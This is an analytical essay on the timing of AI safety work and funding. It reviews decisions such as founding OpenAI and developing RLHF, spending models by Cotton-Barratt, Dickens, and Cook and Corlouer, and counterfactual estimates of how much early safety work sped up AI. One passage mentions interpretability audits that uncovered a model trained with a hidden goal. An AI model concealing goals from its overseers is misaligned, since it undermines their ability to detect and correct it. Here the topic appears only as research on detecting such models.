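| Recommending DeepMind to investors, 2010 | Money and attention might start a race | A giant company would own it within four years |
| Founding OpenAI, 2015 | Open access to powerful AI would be dangerous | The company would become secretive and commercial |
| Funding OpenAI for a board seat, 2017 | The funder was too close to the people it funded | The board could not remove its chief executive |
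| Developing human feedback, 2017 | It might be useful in products | It would help to sell chatbots to hundreds of millions of people |
| Releasing ChatGPT, 2022 | Rivals would hurry to respond | How large the response would be |

Training with human feedback is the best example of a harm that came from acting too early. In 2017 researchers used the method to teach simulated robots to move, and hardly anyone foresaw a commercial chatbot. More discussion among experts might not have helped. Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI's strategy, praised its 2020 paper on summaries because the researchers had measured how the method breaks down when a model is optimized too hard for its score. But if waiting would have helped, a short wait would have been enough. By 2021 the commercial value of language models was becoming obvious, and researchers could have stopped improving them then, just as Janus and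 Kulveit's group kept quiet about their own ideas.

The board seat is a different case, because nobody could have learned from an essay how OpenAI's staff and investors would behave when the board dismissed Altman. Someone had to try that form of control to find out, and the lesson is useful to anyone designing the next form of control.

Most of the other harms did not result from a lack of study. Dai had argued against the Singularity Institute's plan since 2004, so his criticism does not rely on hindsight. The movement was also examining its options at the time. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an online series begun in 2012, listed raising awareness, forming a team to build safe AI, speeding up some technologies relative to others, and studying how to confine an AI system. OpenAI's founders had read the case against openness within weeks, and they went ahead.

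Ngo's explanation is that people, himself included, wanted to matter, liked money and status, and were afraid to criticise powerful friends. He once strongly downvoted a post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. Another ten years of strategy research would have left those motives in place and given clever people more arguments for acting on them.

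Advice to wait would also have mostly restrained cautious people, such as Kulveit's group, because they were the most likely to follow it. Musk and Altman would probably have gone ahead, with fewer safety researchers to recruit and fewer to object. Rules about particular acts would have addressed the harms more directly. Such rules could have barred people from recommending a company whose success they feared or funding one run by their housemates, and required them to say publicly what would make them stop. People could have followed all of these rules in 2010 or 2017 and still started research, training and institution-building as early as they liked.

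## Models of when to spend on AI safety

Several researchers have modeled how early to start AI safety work and how quickly to fund it. Their models share three assumptions: nobody knows the deadline, extra work does less good the more of it people do at once or have already done, and resources grow if people hold some back, because investments earn returns and recruits attract other recruits. The first two assumptions are mostly reasons to start now, while the third is a reason to save. The models leave out most of the option value of waiting, because the people in them already know which work helps and are only choosing when to do it.

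### Preparing for AI that comes early

In 2014, Ord advised leaving most research on specific risks until later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if AI arrives early, only the people already working on it will have had time to prepare, whereas many others will also have had time if it arrives late.

This matters because he expected diminishing returns. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One extra researcher-year is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will get 100 researcher-years as on one that will get 1,000.

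Cotton-Barratt compared a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with the same work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He collected rough estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the probabilities and five for each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI, relative to later AI | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
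| Relevance of today's work to early AI, relative to later AI | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work that later AI will receive, relative to early AI | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on later AI, relative to early AI | 3 | 1 to 10 |

If work today has no effect on how much work others do, its relative value is the product of the probability, the relevance and the total work. Using the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so preparing for early AI does about three times as much good as preparing for later AI, even though early AI is much less likely.

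Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the field grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the work done so far would then leave the total 1% larger at every later date, which adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. The comparison now depends only on the probabilities and the work already done, so preparing for early AI is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as preparing for later AI. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two results, and tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early AI.

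The estimates can't support much more than that, because multiplying the lowest figures for the direct value of work gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150. One of the inputs has also changed a lot since then. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the fifty years after that would replace 0.22 with 1 and get 15 and 3, so work on early AI would be worth more under both assumptions. The real figures are probably lower, since far more people now work on early AI than in 2015.

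He also suspected that people neglect the possibility of early AI because they fear embarrassment. Someone who correctly gives it a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing will almost certainly look foolish at the end.

### A funder who can save

Donors can save money for later more easily than researchers can save working hours. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, modelled how fast donors should spend that money in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021). He treated all AI safety donors as one funder who decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. In the model, AGI arrives at an unknown date, and making it safe takes an unknown amount of research. If the funder has paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things. If not, everyone dies and the money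 is worth nothing.

If AGI is very unlikely this decade, the funder should spend nothing yet. With a median date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median a century away, the funder should save for 50 years and then spend about 1% a year. Even with a median only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, falling to 1% or 2% if AGI has not arrived by then.

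That low ceiling depends heavily on the value assigned to leftover money. In an earlier draft Dickens gave it no value, and the funder spent much faster, sometimes everything at once. He changed this because a funder with nothing else to buy will obviously spend a lot on safety. One reader objected that if safe AGI brings an enormously good future, the money a charity has left by then hardly matters compared with the chance of getting there. The objection is strong for anyone whose main aim is to prevent extinction.

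Another reader asked how the model would apply to people instead of money. Dickens tried a case where the movement had 1% of the labour it needed, recruiting increased its workforce by 20% a year and the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050 and then start research. Such a movement would have done no research if AGI came in the 2030s, and it would have hardly any experienced researchers to train its recruits.

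### Money, research and influence

The most detailed model is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. It also has a single funder, who chooses each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers and governments. Three stocks change over time. With *M* for money, *R* for research, *I* for influence, and *x* and *y* for yearly spending on research and influence, the authors' central guesses give these yearly changes:

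- Money changes by *rM* − *x* − *y*, where *r* is its rate of growth.
- Research changes by *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*, because some of it goes out of date.
- Influence changes by *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*. It fades quickly, and *c* falls as more people compete for it.

With the exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research, so rushing research late is expensive. Ignoring interest and obsolescence, $100 million spread evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as $100 million spent in one year. Influence also becomes more expensive over time. Cook guessed that a dollar bought only 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

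The model combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness. As preparedness rises, the chance that AGI goes well increases slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it then goes well, and reduces the result by 2% for every year of waiting, to allow for other catastrophes. The funder wants the spending plan with the highest total across all years.

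Cook and Corlouer solved this for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. The gain here is the minimum relative improvement over spending 4% of capital a year, a rate they thought was probably higher than the community's.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: best yearly rate, 2022–2030 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Easy: gain | 38% | 18% | 12% |
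| Medium: best yearly rate, 2022–2030 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Medium: gain | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard: best yearly rate, 2022–2030 | 35% | 8% | 5% |
| Hard: gain | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The rates are rough, and the authors give slightly different ones elsewhere for some of the hard cases. They conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They put the typical gain at 5% to 15% over spending only investment returns, and at 15% to 50% over the community's projected path, though five of their nine cases have minimum gains below 12.5%. These gains are relative, so an improvement of 15% would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%.

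The amount of money a funder has matters more than when the funder spends it. In the model's central case, halving the starting money lowers the funder's score by 31%, from 0.32 to 0.22, and starting with ten times as much raises the score to 0.67.

They also varied how much research depends on earlier results. In the model, the best plan is to spend faster both when each result makes the next one harder to get and when it makes the next one easier. They could explain the second finding more readily than the first, so the model doesn't yet firmly support the argument from serial research time.

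### Why the recommended rates differ

With AGI expected in about a decade, the funder in Dickens's model spends 5% of its capital a year, while the funder in Cook and Corlouer's spends 25% to 35%. Part of the gap arises because Dickens's funder wants some money left over after AGI, while Cook and Corlouer's cares only about whether AGI goes well. In a later comment, Cook guessed that capital would most likely be useless after superintelligence, and that donors should therefore give more aggressively.

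The two models also treat rapid spending differently. Dickens lets a funder turn any sum into research instantly, so the funder loses nothing by holding money back until AGI looks close. Cook and Corlouer penalise spending large sums at once and make influence more expensive for a funder who waits. They also assume that the community's money grows 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. At 20% growth, a funder can spend a fifth of the capital every year without reducing it, so a high spending rate may be sustainable.

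The gap shrinks when the model accounts for uncertainty in its inputs. It has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". A month after publication, he ran the model again with a range of values for nearly every input. The best fixed spending rate was then 4% to 6% a year, close to Dickens's figure for early AI. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Even in 2022, the 35% figure was a poor basis for most people's spending decisions.

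One reviewer, who had modelled spending over time himself, thought the approach was on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of it has to consider how other donors will respond, which makes the problem game-theoretic and much harder to solve. He also found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned the option of spending quickly after a clear warning that AGI is close, which had appeared to raise the chance of success by 36% to 56%. Cook replied that the main results assume no such warning, so this error should not affect them.

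### What knowing the date is worth

Cook later extended the model to estimate how much a funder gains from learning when AGI will arrive. He compared a funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2027 with one whose median is 2039. Each follows the best plan for their own estimate, then learns that the other date was right and changes plan.

His summary says that a funder gains about 40% by going from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, and about 20% by going the other way. But in his worked example, the larger gain is in the opposite direction. Learning that AGI will come early raises the funder's score from 0.178 to 0.213, or 20%, whereas learning that it will come later raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, or 35%. He also says in his discussion that people who are very confident of an early date have the most to gain from better forecasts, so he probably swapped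 the directions in the summary. The example's result also makes sense, because a funder who wrongly expects AGI in 2027 spends most of the money by then, while one who wrongly expects it in 2039 is still spending at a fair rate when it comes.

This calculation estimates the value of one kind of strategic clarity, a better forecast of the date, and that value is high for someone who is confident and wrong. But most funders are already unsure. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early date is worth very little, because a plan that suits one level of confidence suits the other nearly as well. Postponing all spending until forecasts improve would therefore make sense only if the forecasts were going to become decisive, which Ord doubts. The calculation also does not measure the value of learning which work is useful.

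### The inputs in 2026

Cook and Corlouer's middle case matched the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for AGI was then 2040. Forecasts in 2026 still range from the next year or so to about 2050, so all three of the model's dates have defenders, but four of the years it covers have passed. The curve Cook and Corlouer fitted to the dates also gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years, so it can't represent Christiano's view of the next twelve months.

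The model's estimate of available money became outdated within weeks, when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The estimate put the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's, and assumed that at least $4 billion of the total would go to AI risk. Without his fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion for AI risk. Donors can lose the money they save, but only the version of the model with uncertain inputs allowed capital to shrink.

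Far more money became potentially available when Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than to causes such as global health. The founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable according to the company's filing, as reported a month earlier by Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. If 15% of the pledged money went to AI risk, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed for the community as a whole, that would be about $17 billion.

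Their guess about growth has held up better. They assumed that spending on safety research had been rising 25% a year, and the number of technical researchers has since grown at about that rate.

With more money and less time, the model's best spending rate would be higher than in 2022. Actual spending is low. Guesses made before the listing put yearly spending by non-profits at about $1 billion, or 1% to 2.5% of the $40 billion to $100 billion available for AI safety. But the model assumes that the funder can always find something to buy and that returns diminish in the same way every year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges this assumption. It argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be too little time to train researchers and start projects that could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars. Forethought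 therefore suggests that people who can do useful work immediately should plan for AI arriving early, while funders should plan for a date closer to 2035.

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought make a new case for saving in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think investments in AI might multiply a donor's money 10 to 100 times, and that donors could then hire AI systems in place of scarce human staff. They argue that donors should spend most of their money while AI is rapidly improving itself. MacAskill worries that the plan would fail if giving money well depends on learning from real projects one after another, a process that more AI labour could not speed up.

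*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply for the funding platform Manifund, reports that MacAskill's draft suggested large donors give about 5% of their budgets before the end of 2029. Manifund suggests 30% to 50%. Per year, that is roughly 1.5% compared with 9% to 15%, which is nearly the same as the gap between Dickens's figure and Cook and Corlouer's.

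Her best argument is that future donors already hold AI stock. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, everyone else's stock will have grown tenfold too, and $10 billion might be 1% of the total. She assumes that other donors are about to give $100 billion a year, which is high. But even with $37 billion a year, one estimate Pollard cites for giving to all causes, the donor's share would still fall to about 3%. On Cotton-Barratt's view of diminishing returns, a donation's value depends on its share of total funding, so investing gains a donor very little when all the other donors have made the same investment.

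### Spending that does harm

None of these models allows early spending to make things worse. In Dickens's model, research can be insufficient but never harmful. Cotton-Barratt warned that if work to prepare for AI arriving soon grew too large and was presented too confidently, it might look silly when AI hadn't arrived by then, and make people less willing to listen later. He thought people could guard against this, and he left it out of the equations.

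Cook and Corlouer treat the date of AGI as independent of what the funder does. They accept that heavy spending might draw attention to AI and speed up investment in it, and that influence might be used to slow AI down, but they expected that leaving out either effect would make little difference to the results. One of their examples of spending on influence is investing in AI companies to affect their decisions. In the model, such investment always adds to preparedness, but critics blame this kind of spending for starting the AI race.

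Even a modest acceleration of AGI could cancel the gains from spending early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of preparation raises the chance of AGI going well by 2 percentage points, and that spending early adds another 3 points by any given date. If the same spending also brings AGI forward by 18 months, the lost preparation time cancels those 3 points. Paying a graduate student to study interpretability seems very unlikely to speed up AGI that much, but helping to found an AI company quite possibly would, so the models are a much better guide to the first kind of spending than to the second.

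## Weighing forgone benefits against visible harms

Whether early action on AI safety was worthwhile depends on the alternative, which could be the same action some years later, no action at all, or a better-chosen action at the same time. Critics and defenders often have different alternatives in mind, so they can agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions.

A hypothetical programme began training safety researchers in 2014, and its graduates later helped found an AI company. On an invented scale, it did 10 points of good and 4 of harm, for a net score of 6. If the organisers had waited until 2019, they would have trained fewer people and supplied fewer founders, for a net score of 5 − 1 = 4. If they had started in 2014 but steered graduates away from AI companies, the net score would have been 9 − 1 = 8.

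| Alternative | Its net score | Advantage of the actual programme |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | +6 |
| The same programme in 2019 | 4 | +2 |
| A better-chosen programme in 2014 | 8 | −2 |

Both the defender who calls this programme a clear success and the critic who calls it a mistake are right, but only the comparison with 2019 is about delay. Most of the decisions that Landau-Taylor and Ngo criticise look bad compared with a better choice the same people could have made in the same year, so these criticisms don't support waiting.

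"No action" is the hardest alternative to picture, because other people would still have acted. A comment in *evalu's shortform* imagines a world where Yudkowsky and his circle never raised the subject. People there still take up AI safety, but they follow whatever ideas spread easily, avoid disagreeing with allies, and are too panicked to think carefully. On this view, the early movement mostly improved the quality of reasoning about AI safety. Nobody has tested this view, which is flattering to members of that movement.

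Another writer sketched a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, in which large firms discover the value of bigger language models several years later than they actually did. Chips are much cheaper by then, so progress is faster once it starts, and hardly anyone is watching for danger. The writer admits this is a story, not evidence. One reader thought a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much like the real one, perhaps six months to a year behind and with less work on alignment.

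### Counting the years an action gained

After choosing an alternative, an evaluator can work through five steps:

1. Estimate how many years sooner the action produced its result, assuming that nobody else would have stepped in.
2. Multiply by the chance that nobody else would have done the same thing at about the same time. This is the discount for replaceability.
3. Value the remaining years in the light of the deadline. They matter most if they decide whether the work is ready in time.
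4. Put each harm through the same three steps.
5. Subtract the harms from the benefits.

Suppose early researchers produced a method for auditing AI models five years sooner than a late start would have allowed, and there was a 60% chance that others would have produced it just as early without them. The expected gain is 40% of five years, or two years. If each extra year with the method lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, the early work lowers it by 1 point.

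Suppose the same researchers also helped a company bring the deadline forward by six months, again with a 60% chance that someone else would have had the same effect. The expected loss is 0.2 years of preparation. If each lost year adds 2 points of risk, the harm is 0.4 points. All these numbers are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on treating benefits and harms alike.

| What the evaluator discounts | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
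|---|---|---|---|
| Both benefit and harm | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Only the benefit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Only the harm | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

A critic who discounts only the benefit concludes that the researchers achieved nothing, while a defender who discounts only the harm credits them with three and a half times as much good as an even-handed count would.

The two discounts need not be equal, because some results have more people trying to produce them. In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, one participant argues that AI companies will solve any problem that is easy to see, since customers and politicians will complain about it. Solving such a problem early gains little. Companies face no such pressure over problems that are hard to see, so the researchers who work on those are harder to replace. Several rich companies, meanwhile, could have launched a chatbot. This reasoning favours early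 action, but only where the early researchers worked on problems that companies would have ignored. Much of what human feedback achieved was teaching models to follow instructions, which companies would not have ignored.

### How much would have happened anyway

The most explicit attempt to estimate a harm in this way is *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), in which Christiano made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his own work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and early language models. He thought that between 2017 and 2020 he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He put himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI the most, but not the top ten.

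One critic who replied thought the harm was much larger. The critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback. But the critic also estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano could therefore accept the $10 billion figure, which was only 2% to 5% of the total and might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks.

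The critic answered that this money went more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, and so did perhaps three to five times as much damage per dollar. By Christiano's conversion, that would still be only 3 to 10 weeks. The larger worry was a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies, which a calculation based on average dollars can't capture. After reading that ChatGPT had gained 100 million monthly users in two months, the critic raised the estimate of its impact by half.

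Another reader argued that Christiano's work on human feedback had either done no good, because other people would have developed the technique anyway, or done harm, because they would not have. Christiano replied that in most of science, people's main effect is to make things happen sooner, and that the size of a harm has to be compared with the benefits. He was right to reject the dilemma, but his point about timing also applies to the harm. If he brought useful alignment work forward by a year, he may also have brought commercial chatbots forward by a year.

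Other people have guessed at other parts of the history, and their figures are much larger.

| What the comparison removes | How much later AI would have been | Who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| Anthropic, as a competitor in 2022–2023 | 3 to 5 months | An online commenter, 2023 |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | 6 to 12 months | An online commenter, 2025 |
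| OpenAI's bets on larger models and human feedback | 3 to 7 years, for a system like ChatGPT | An online commenter, 2023 |

These figures are informed guesses at best. Another participant in the discussion that produced the last one thought Google had been only about six months from its own release.

Estimates differ partly because some imagine a world without one person and others a world without the whole movement. If a hundred people each brought powerful AI forward by four days, together they brought it forward by about 13 months, even though each could call their own share negligible. Critics accuse the movement as a whole of speeding up AI, so they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the movement, not just without one member.

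The commenter who guessed three to seven years used two extreme cases to explain another part of the spread in estimates. If the price of computing power determines when AGI arrives, OpenAI's early work did not change that date and only gave researchers GPT-3 and GPT-4 to study sooner. If new ideas determine the date, finding one early brings AGI forward. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second case. Even the first case is not very reassuring, because early success attracted money for more chips, the same problem that weakened Christiano's overhang argument.

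Whether rivals would have appeared is a separate dispute. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* makes the strong claim that they would not. It argues that people who believed in AGI drove progress towards it more than money or military rivalry did, and that no major organisation outside those three companies had a solid plan for building it. If the three had closed, nobody might have pursued the idea, as happens with some promising start-up ideas.

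If one of the leading American AI companies stopped today, the others would soon fill its place. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But today's competition doesn't show that DeepMind was replaceable in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015. Many of today's rivals entered because the early companies had shown what was possible, so an evaluator has to estimate how replaceable a company was at the time of the decision.

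### When early action also moves the deadline

Early action can give safety researchers more time by letting them start sooner, but it can also shorten their time by speeding up AI. Simple arithmetic shows when the time gained exceeds the time lost.

If early action starts a line of safety work *d* years sooner but also brings the deadline forward by *m* years, that work has *d* − *m* more years before the deadline. Anything that people begin only after the public becomes alarmed starts no sooner, so it loses *m* years.

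Suppose *d* is 8 and *m* is 2. Safety research then has 16 years instead of 10, a gain of 6. A verification agency that governments set up after the alarm has 5 years to prepare instead of 7.

If only the early work mattered, an eight-year head start would be worth having unless it brought the deadline forward by more than eight years. Counting the later work makes the test stricter. If a year of all the work begun after the alarm is worth *w* times as much as a year of the early work, and a head start of *d* years brings the deadline forward by *m* years, the total gain is (*d* − *m*) − *wm*, which is zero when *m* = *d*/(1 + *w*).

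| Value of a year of later work, relative to a year of early work | Acceleration that cancels an eight-year head start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years |
| 3 | 2 years |
| 10 | About 9 months |
| 30 | About 3 months |

With *d* = 8 and *m* = 2, early action does more good than harm unless a year of the later work is worth more than three times a year of the early work. That is quite possible, because the early field consisted of a few dozen researchers for most of its history, whereas the response to a public alarm includes governments, large companies and thousands of new recruits. If the ratio is ten, early action does more harm than good even if it brings the deadline forward by only nine months. But the later work is partly a product of the early work, and each year of it would have achieved less without the people who trained before ChatGPT.

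The formula also treats all years of a given kind as equal. Early action adds years at the beginning, when researchers have only weak systems to study, and removes them at the end, when they have systems much closer to the dangerous ones. If each late year is worth five early ones, the early field gains 8 early years and loses 2 late years worth 10 early ones, a net loss of 2 even before counting the later work. This objection is weaker for a long chain of dependent steps like those in Soares's model, because a missing year delays the result wherever it falls.

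A third complication favours early action. Whatever brings the deadline forward may also bring the alarm forward, and if the alarm comes *k* years sooner, the later work loses only *m* − *k* years. One participant in a 2023 discussion of OpenAI argued that most alignment research done before language models was aimed at the wrong kind of machine, so the useful years for research run from the arrival of language models to the arrival of AGI. If that interval is about the same length whenever it begins, the later work loses no time when both ends come sooner. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that OpenAI deserved any credit for alerting the public, because some other product would have done so at about the same stage of AI's development. Both may be right, in which case the later work would lose very little, but the developers of a famous chatbot could not claim the alarm as an extra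 benefit of launching it.

Few individual acts could move the deadline by two years. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the AI Futures Project's model to the waiting period that Amodei proposed. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days, because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. By the same logic, a company that gets a slightly better model a little early brings superintelligence forward only a little. However, the calculation covers a period in which AI does much of the research, so it doesn't show how much difference an introduction to an investor made in 2010.

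*d* and *m* also often come from different acts. An interpretability paper can give the field a head start with hardly any acceleration, while founding an AI company may cause a lot of acceleration and give little head start. Combining the two is fair only if the head start could not have happened without the acceleration, as when a single talk recruits both a safety researcher and a company founder.

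### Why the evidence is lopsided

The harms attributed to early action can be tied to specific people and dates, and in some cases to emails disclosed in court. *What just happened?* says that the part alignment researchers played in advancing AI is apparent even to outsiders who investigate the field, such as Mallaby and Hao. No journalist could write the equivalent book about a catastrophe that early research averted, because there would be no date, no victims, and nobody who remembered how it was prevented.

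The visible harms are less certain than they look. People can see that safety-minded people helped to start companies and that AI then advanced quickly. Whether this did the harm critics fear depends on how well prepared the world is at the deadline, which has not arrived. Critics who count companies and defenders who count institutes are therefore both measuring an intermediate step.

Defenders of early action often cite the organisations and programmes it has produced as evidence of its benefits. In 2026, after Dylan Matthews admitted on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had been wrong about AI, readers argued about what the AI safety movement had achieved. One listed better-staffed government institutes and independent evaluators, training programmes, and much policy advocacy. Another objected that these were all steps towards a benefit, and that sceptics doubted whether they led to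 one. The first reader agreed but replied that AI had not yet been able to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a fair answer, but it also means that the same list of organisations could exist whether early action had lowered the risk, raised it or left it unchanged.

The people who report the results of early action are usually the ones who took it. Segerie, writing as Charbel Raphael, discloses that he co-founded ML4Good, a series of training camps. He reports that 98% of participants would recommend it and that, by their own estimates, about half of the resulting work would not be happening without it. But participants are poorly placed to say what they would have done otherwise. Someone who found a career through a training camp can easily imagine never having found that career, and may not consider that they would have joined another camp a year later.

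Amodei's recent decision to delay the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks shows how far an insider's assessment can differ from an outsider's. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei was comparing six weeks with the few months that separate Anthropic from its rivals, while Lifland was asking when dangerous AI will arrive. A delay can therefore be a large sacrifice for a company and still barely postpone dangerous AI. People who gave up well-paid jobs to work on safety can make the same mistake about their own careers if they judge their impact by how much they gave up.

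### Whether companies would have done interpretability anyway

The sceptic who started the 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum also thought companies would have paid for interpretability research without any encouragement, because customers don't want a black box. He suspected that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement.

One reader answered that interpretability tools can now identify misaligned models, citing the audit in which three teams found a hidden goal. The sceptic was unimpressed, partly because those teams had access to the training data. A third reader noticed that the two were arguing about different questions. Evidence that interpretability works does not show that the safety movement made the field start sooner or grow faster.

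The reader who had cited the audit then tried to provide evidence on that point by plotting citations of each company's recent interpretability papers against its score from AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies on safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of everyone else. He called this the result of a dumb search and warned that Anthropic's way of publishing affected its citation count, but he expected almost any definition of interpretability to give the same order.

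If customers' dislike of black boxes were the whole explanation, companies that sell similar products to similar customers should invest similar amounts. The comparison is some evidence that people's motives matter too. It can't settle the argument, because there are only a handful of companies, and the leaders also had more money and stronger research traditions than most of the rest. A website that gives credit for safety research will also tend to rate companies higher for publishing it, so part of the correlation comes from the rating method. Citations measure how much other researchers noticed a method, not whether it made any model safer.

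Companies can also adopt useful techniques that their rivals publish without paying for the research, so a low count at one of Anthropic's rivals doesn't show what that rival would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Comparing companies in the 2020s also can't show when interpretability research would have begun without the people who started it in the 2010s.

Matthews gives Chris Olah, who was working on AI at Google in 2015 and later co-founded Anthropic, much of the credit for founding mechanistic interpretability. Nobody was then selling chatbots to customers who might worry about what was inside them, so customer demand can't explain how the field started. Google employed him anyway, which suggests that companies will sometimes fund such work out of curiosity.

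Demand may explain more of the growth since 2022. If companies would have begun the work after ChatGPT's release anyway, the early start brought the first hidden-goal audit forward by two to three years at most. But a company that wanted only a reliable product might never have paid for the long chain of research. It might reasonably have stopped after buying the tool that did best in controlled tests, which worked only by exchanging messages with the model.

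### Better ways to find out

Researchers could improve on a single chart by following companies over time. For example, OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024, so they could check whether its testing, publications or release decisions then changed relative to companies that had kept theirs. They would still need to interpret the result carefully, because people often resign after a company's priorities have already shifted. Countries are harder to compare. Britain founded its AI institute early, but it is also home to DeepMind and its government wanted a role in AI, so its results can't be attributed to early safety work alone.

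Training programmes offer the best chance of a real experiment because they turn away many good applicants. Suppose a programme gave places to a random half of 100 borderline candidates. If 75% of those given places and 50% of the others were working in AI safety two years later, a gap that large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred trials. One intake would therefore be enough to measure a large effect on careers. The experiment would not measure the effect on risk, and it could exaggerate the effect on the size of the field, since someone given a place might take a job that another borderline candidate would have had.

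For one-off decisions, structured expert estimates are probably the best available method. An organiser could ask both critics and defenders when the result would have come without the action, who else would have produced it, and how far the action moved the deadline. Each person would answer for both harms and benefits before seeing anyone else's figures. The guesses about OpenAI and ChatGPT range from weeks to years partly because people were answering different questions. Asking everyone the same questions would remove that part of the disagreement, but not a bias that all the experts shared. Most of the people who know this history well took part in it, so a panel should also include historians of technology and investors who turned the same companies down.

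Recording predictions in advance would prevent people from revising some of them in hindsight. Before founding an institute, its backers could write down what they expect to exist in three years with and without it, and what they would count as a backfire. They could check only half of the forecast, since only one of the two futures will happen, but that would still show whether they are usually too optimistic.

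People who withhold an idea for making AI more capable could still leave a record of it. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's retrospective suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash of the idea, a short code that hides what they wrote but can later prove it. Once someone else publishes the same idea, those who withheld it can reveal their text. If a group hashed an idea in 2023 and others announced it in 2024, publishing at once could have brought it forward by about a year. This would measure replaceability directly, and almost no other method does.

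Another participant had considered doing this but decided against it. To prove the idea was good, he would have had to write it up in detail and perhaps run experiments, which is a lot of work for something he did not mean to use. People could also seal hundreds of vague ideas and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. A trusted archive that limited the number of entries would reduce that problem, but somebody would have to run it and keep it secure.

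### What climate economists could measure

A proper estimate of the cost of delay compares different starting dates for reaching the same goal, as economists have done for climate change. In 2014 the White House Council of Economic Advisers reviewed 16 studies of delayed emissions cuts. Researchers had modelled the cost of meeting the same limit on greenhouse gases if action started immediately and if it started later. On average, each decade of delay raised the cost by about 40%. At that rate, two decades of delay would nearly double it (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Delay raises the cost because countries keep building power stations that last for decades, and must then cut emissions faster.

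The Council also estimated the cost of missing the target. If delay let warming reach 3°C instead of 2°C, the added damage would be worth about 0.9% of global output every year. This differs from the Council's other calculation, which assumes that the world still meets the target but pays more to do so.

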